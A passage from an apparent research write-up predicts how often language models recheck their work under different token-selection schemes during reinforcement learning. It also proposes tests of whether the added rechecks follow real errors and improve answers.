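| Uniform, entropy, causal or shuffled | About 10%, apart from random drift |
| Surprisal | Above 10% if rechecks mostly occur in solutions that are going well, below it if they mostly occur in solutions that are going badly |

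These predictions come from the neutral-token calculation, which treats each position separately, so shared parameters could change the result. Repeating the injected-error test and the four-way test after training would show whether any additional rechecks came after real errors and improved the answers. If reinforcement learning removed both words, as it removed the planted "Wait," in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the comparison would fail and researchers would need a model in which rechecking is more useful.
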